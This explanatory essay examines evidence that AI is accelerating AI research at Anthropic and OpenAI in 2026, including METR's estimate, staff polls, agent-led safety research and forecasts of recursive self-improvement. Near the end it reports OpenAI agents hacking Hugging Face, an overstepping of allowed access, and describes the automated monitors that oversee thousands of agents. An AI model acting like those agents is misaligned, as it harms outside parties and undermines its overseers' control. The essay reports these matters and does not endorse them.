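Anthropic has already found that people cannot review code as quickly as Claude can write it. Its automated reviewer might take over some of that work. The company tested the reviewer on past changes to its code and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on the Claude website. If people leave more of the review to Claude, the work speeds up, but they see less of what Claude is doing.

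Claude also does some work that people would not otherwise have done. In April 2026 it made more than 800 repairs that reduced one kind of error by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the repairs would have taken a person four years. If nobody would have spent that long on them, Anthropic gained more reliable software but did not save four years of labour.

OpenAI's researchers ran more experiments per person in August 2026 than in any other month since the company began counting in January 2025. They were also using agents more, but the company had much more computing power too, so the agents may explain only part of the increase.

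### An outside estimate of Anthropic's pace

METR, a Berkeley non-profit that tests AI models, tried to measure the change in pace directly. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR spent about 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data, including benchmark scores for unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 members of staff.

METR relied partly on an index that combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models had risen at 1.9 times their earlier rate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks, but it would not have been surprised if the true figure was 1.3 or 3.

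METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not cause the acceleration. It attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI, an estimate it considered highly uncertain, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). If the pace has doubled and AI supplied 80 per cent of the increase, AI alone would have made progress about 1.8 times as fast. METR's lower and upper figures give 1.24 and 2.6 times.

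Anthropic had earlier found that AI had not produced a sustained doubling of its pace. METR's central estimate of the speedup from AI alone is still slightly below a doubling, but its range includes one. The exact figure matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Ajeya Cotra of METR thought the company had already crossed it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but said those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

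There are also reasons to think METR's estimate is too high. Its index covers tasks that are easy to check, and models may have improved less at other kinds of work. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make a return to normal look like an acceleration.

The public cannot check much of METR's case because Anthropic removed most of the evidence the researchers found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the removal in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He wrote that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. He agreed that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research but thought it was hard to say exactly how much.

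METR does not accept payment for such work, but KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that AI companies give METR free access to their models. METR's estimate is therefore more independent than Anthropic's own figures, though it still depends on data Anthropic supplied.

The blogger thezvi wrote in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the acceleration is clearer when the data include unreleased models, and that someone who looked only at public models could still argue that the rate of progress had not changed, apart from one jump with Mythos. He also noted that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected progress to be only 1.15 to 1.3 times faster in 2026.

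### Why employees report much larger gains

Anthropic's staff think AI helps them far more than METR's estimate suggests. In a March 2026 poll of 130 research employees, the median respondent estimated producing four times as much with Mythos Preview as without AI. By October, users of the best internal model estimated that they were on average 12 times as productive as without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. That was about double what staff had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

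METR considered the October answers very weak evidence because they came from informal Slack polls that people answered with little effort. In May, METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic for relying on a staff survey in a risk report, citing the small sample, the wording and the difficulty of getting accurate answers to such questions. People may remember the times Claude solved a problem quickly more readily than the time they spent correcting it.

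Both estimates could still be right. If researchers' own work used to take up 55 per cent of the time needed for progress, and they now do it 12 times faster while the rest takes as long as before, overall progress would be about twice as fast. The other 45 per cent might be time spent waiting for training runs to finish. Even infinitely fast researchers would make progress only 2.2 times faster than before, and any further acceleration would have to come from shortening that 45 per cent.

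METR's findings suggest that this ceiling may not hold. The organization saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks in algorithms, computing power or data that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months, although it was not confident in this conclusion. Researchers might also use the waiting time to run smaller experiments, as Yudkowsky expected faster thinkers to do, or to ask AI to predict which experiments are worth running.

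A doubling of pace is large, but a runaway also requires the improved models to keep raising the pace even as further gains become harder to find. The published estimates have risen, but they do not measure how much each new model sped up work on the next. Anthropic's documentation for Opus 5.5 gave a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, its documentation for Haiku 5.5 gave 1.7, and METR then found 1.9. METR's figure is higher partly because it includes newer models that Anthropic has not released, so the three figures are overlapping estimates of one trend.

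### Research without an answer key

Favaro and Clark's best example of AI leading research comes from an experiment in April 2026. Anthropic gave Claude agents the safety problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of the gap closed between the weak model's performance alone and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23 per cent of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97 per cent in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of computing.

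The agents proposed the hypotheses and designed every experiment. But if the two researchers each worked 40 hours, the agents had ten times as many hours. People also chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, so the agents could always tell whether they were making progress. The method the agents found did not transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells.

On a problem without a scoring rule, agents would also have to judge what counts as a convincing answer. Anthropic has tested Claude's judgement on smaller decisions. Its researchers found 129 moments in real work sessions where a person had taken an unhelpful detour, showed Claude each session up to that point, and asked what it would do next. Another Claude model, which could see how the session had ended, then compared Claude's suggestion with the person's choice. It rated Mythos Preview's suggestion better in 64 per cent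 of cases, against 51 per cent for the best model in November 2025.

Anthropic had selected these moments because the person could have done better. In 127 other moments when the person's next move was already strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 per cent of the time. Claude might therefore be a useful second opinion for a researcher who is stuck. But a researcher who always followed its advice would override many of her own good decisions, and she may not know at the time whether her next move is already strong.

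OpenAI reported that its agents' success rates on researchers' tasks generally rose between January and July 2026. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), the writer Ramez Naam read OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. Both accounts can be true if the tasks differ, since an agent could get better at everyday requests without making progress on harder research problems.

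### Which loop the laboratories have started

In June 2025, before most of these measurements, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* that the takeoff had started. He granted that people using AI to speed up AI research was different from a system rewriting its own code, but called it a "larval version of recursive self-improvement". He also described slower loops, in which the value of AI pays for more data centres and robots eventually help to build other robots. He expected the singularity to happen bit by bit, with each change seeming manageable to people living through it.

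His account begins with people who have better tools and could end with machines that do most of the work. The measurements of 2026 fit its early stages fairly well, because people mostly use AI as an assistant. The measurements provide less support for the word "gentle", because a gradual change in who does the work can still produce a rapid change in ability, and people's willingness to adapt doesn't determine how much time they have to do it.

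Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, which described the chip technology loop, distinguishes it from two others.

| Loop | What AI improves | What else has to happen |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Algorithms, training data and ways of using models | Experiments on existing computers |
| Chip technology | The design of better chips | Factories have to start making the new designs |
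| Chip production | The number of chips | People or robots have to build factories and power supplies |

The software loop could move fastest because a new program can run on computers that already exist. Expanding chip production takes longest, but it could keep adding computing power after the gains from better software ran out.

The laboratories have mainly measured the software loop. METR's finding that faster growth in training compute did not cause Anthropic's acceleration also points to software. This evidence makes Good's idea of a machine designing a better machine more plausible for programs than for hardware. The type of loop also affects who could control a runaway. A software loop could take place largely inside one company, though Hanson doubted this, whereas the other two loops would involve chip designers, manufacturers, builders and probably several countries.

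### Proposals to keep people in the loop

In *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence* (2025), Jason Weston and Jakob Foerster, AI researchers at Meta, proposed building AI that is good at doing research with people, from finding ideas to running experiments, so that both improve together. They argue that this would be safer than letting AI improve itself, and would also reach superintelligence sooner, because current AI still lacks abilities that human researchers have.

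This is a merger account without brain implants, and it is close to what Licklider meant by symbiosis. The argument about speed is plausible as long as people are better than AI at choosing problems and judging results, which Favaro and Clark think is still the case. It weakens if AI learns those skills too. A company that waits for its researchers to understand each step would then fall behind one that doesn't, unless regulators required both to wait.

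Co-improvement also depends on people getting better at research, which none of the laboratories' measures covers. There are some signs that people are getting worse at it. One Anthropic employee, describing days when everything breaks, said "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". At OpenAI, fewer researchers attended sessions where staff helped them with failing experiments, and one team stopped holding the sessions. Agents had probably solved the problems faster, but the researchers may have learned less about how the systems work than they would have from a colleague.

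Favaro and Clark describe three possible futures. In the first, progress stalls, perhaps because research judgement does not improve with more computing power and data. In the second, AI does most of the development while people keep choosing directions and checking results. Favaro and Clark think current evidence points to this second future. In the third, AI becomes able to build its own successors, and the supply of computing power largely determines the pace of progress.

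There are two arguments that human judgement might not hold AI back for long. The first is that most progress comes from scaling something up, finding out what breaks and fixing it, rather than from rare new ideas such as the transformer. The second is that judgement may be another skill that models acquire late. The first argument is stronger, since even a system with mediocre judgement could greatly speed up routine improvements. But if the existing approach reached a limit, further progress would depend on the rare new ideas.

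### Forecasts of full automation

In September 2026, more than twenty researchers published a paper that warned about automated AI research. The group included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. The researchers reported that by mid-2028, according to some tentative extrapolations, AI will complete research projects that take people months. Such projects require many decisions about which results to trust and what to try next. If an AI could make those decisions reliably, people would have little left to decide except which project to pursue.

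According to thezvi, Benjamin Todd extrapolated Anthropic's data and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and might almost fully automate it by the end of that year. Thezvi added that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away.

The headline figures for February and August 2026 are not enough to predict when AI research will be fully automated. If the share of work that Claude leads keeps rising by 25 percentage points every six months, it will reach 100 per cent in early 2028. If it keeps multiplying by the same factor every six months, it would have reached 100 per cent by November 2026, which doesn't fit METR's finding that AI was still mainly assisting people in late October. The easiest tasks may also have been automated first, in which case the share would rise more slowly as it approached 100 per cent. Even if Claude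 led all the work, people would still supervise it.

Human supervision of this work is already thin, and machines do most of the routine checking as well as much of the work. About 30,000 agents were working on Anthropic's most-used internal platform at any one time in August. An automated monitor checked over a billion of their actions that month and blocked more than 21,000, or about one in 47,000. A second system flagged roughly 100,000 records a week for further automated review, and about 50 of those reached a person. Employees also check the work they assign, so people see more than these 50 records.

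People at the companies still decide whether the work should continue. In September, Amodei called for the industry to slow down. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reported that Pachocki wanted a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules. By then, OpenAI had paused some training of its latest models after its agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI software.

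OpenAI's figures suggest how difficult a partial slowdown could be. In August it required researchers to run its most capable model, Astra, in a more secure environment. Over the following week, the computing power used for the Astra experiments it tracked fell by 59 per cent. But researchers found other work for the computers, and increased use by other models made up about 85 per cent of the loss.
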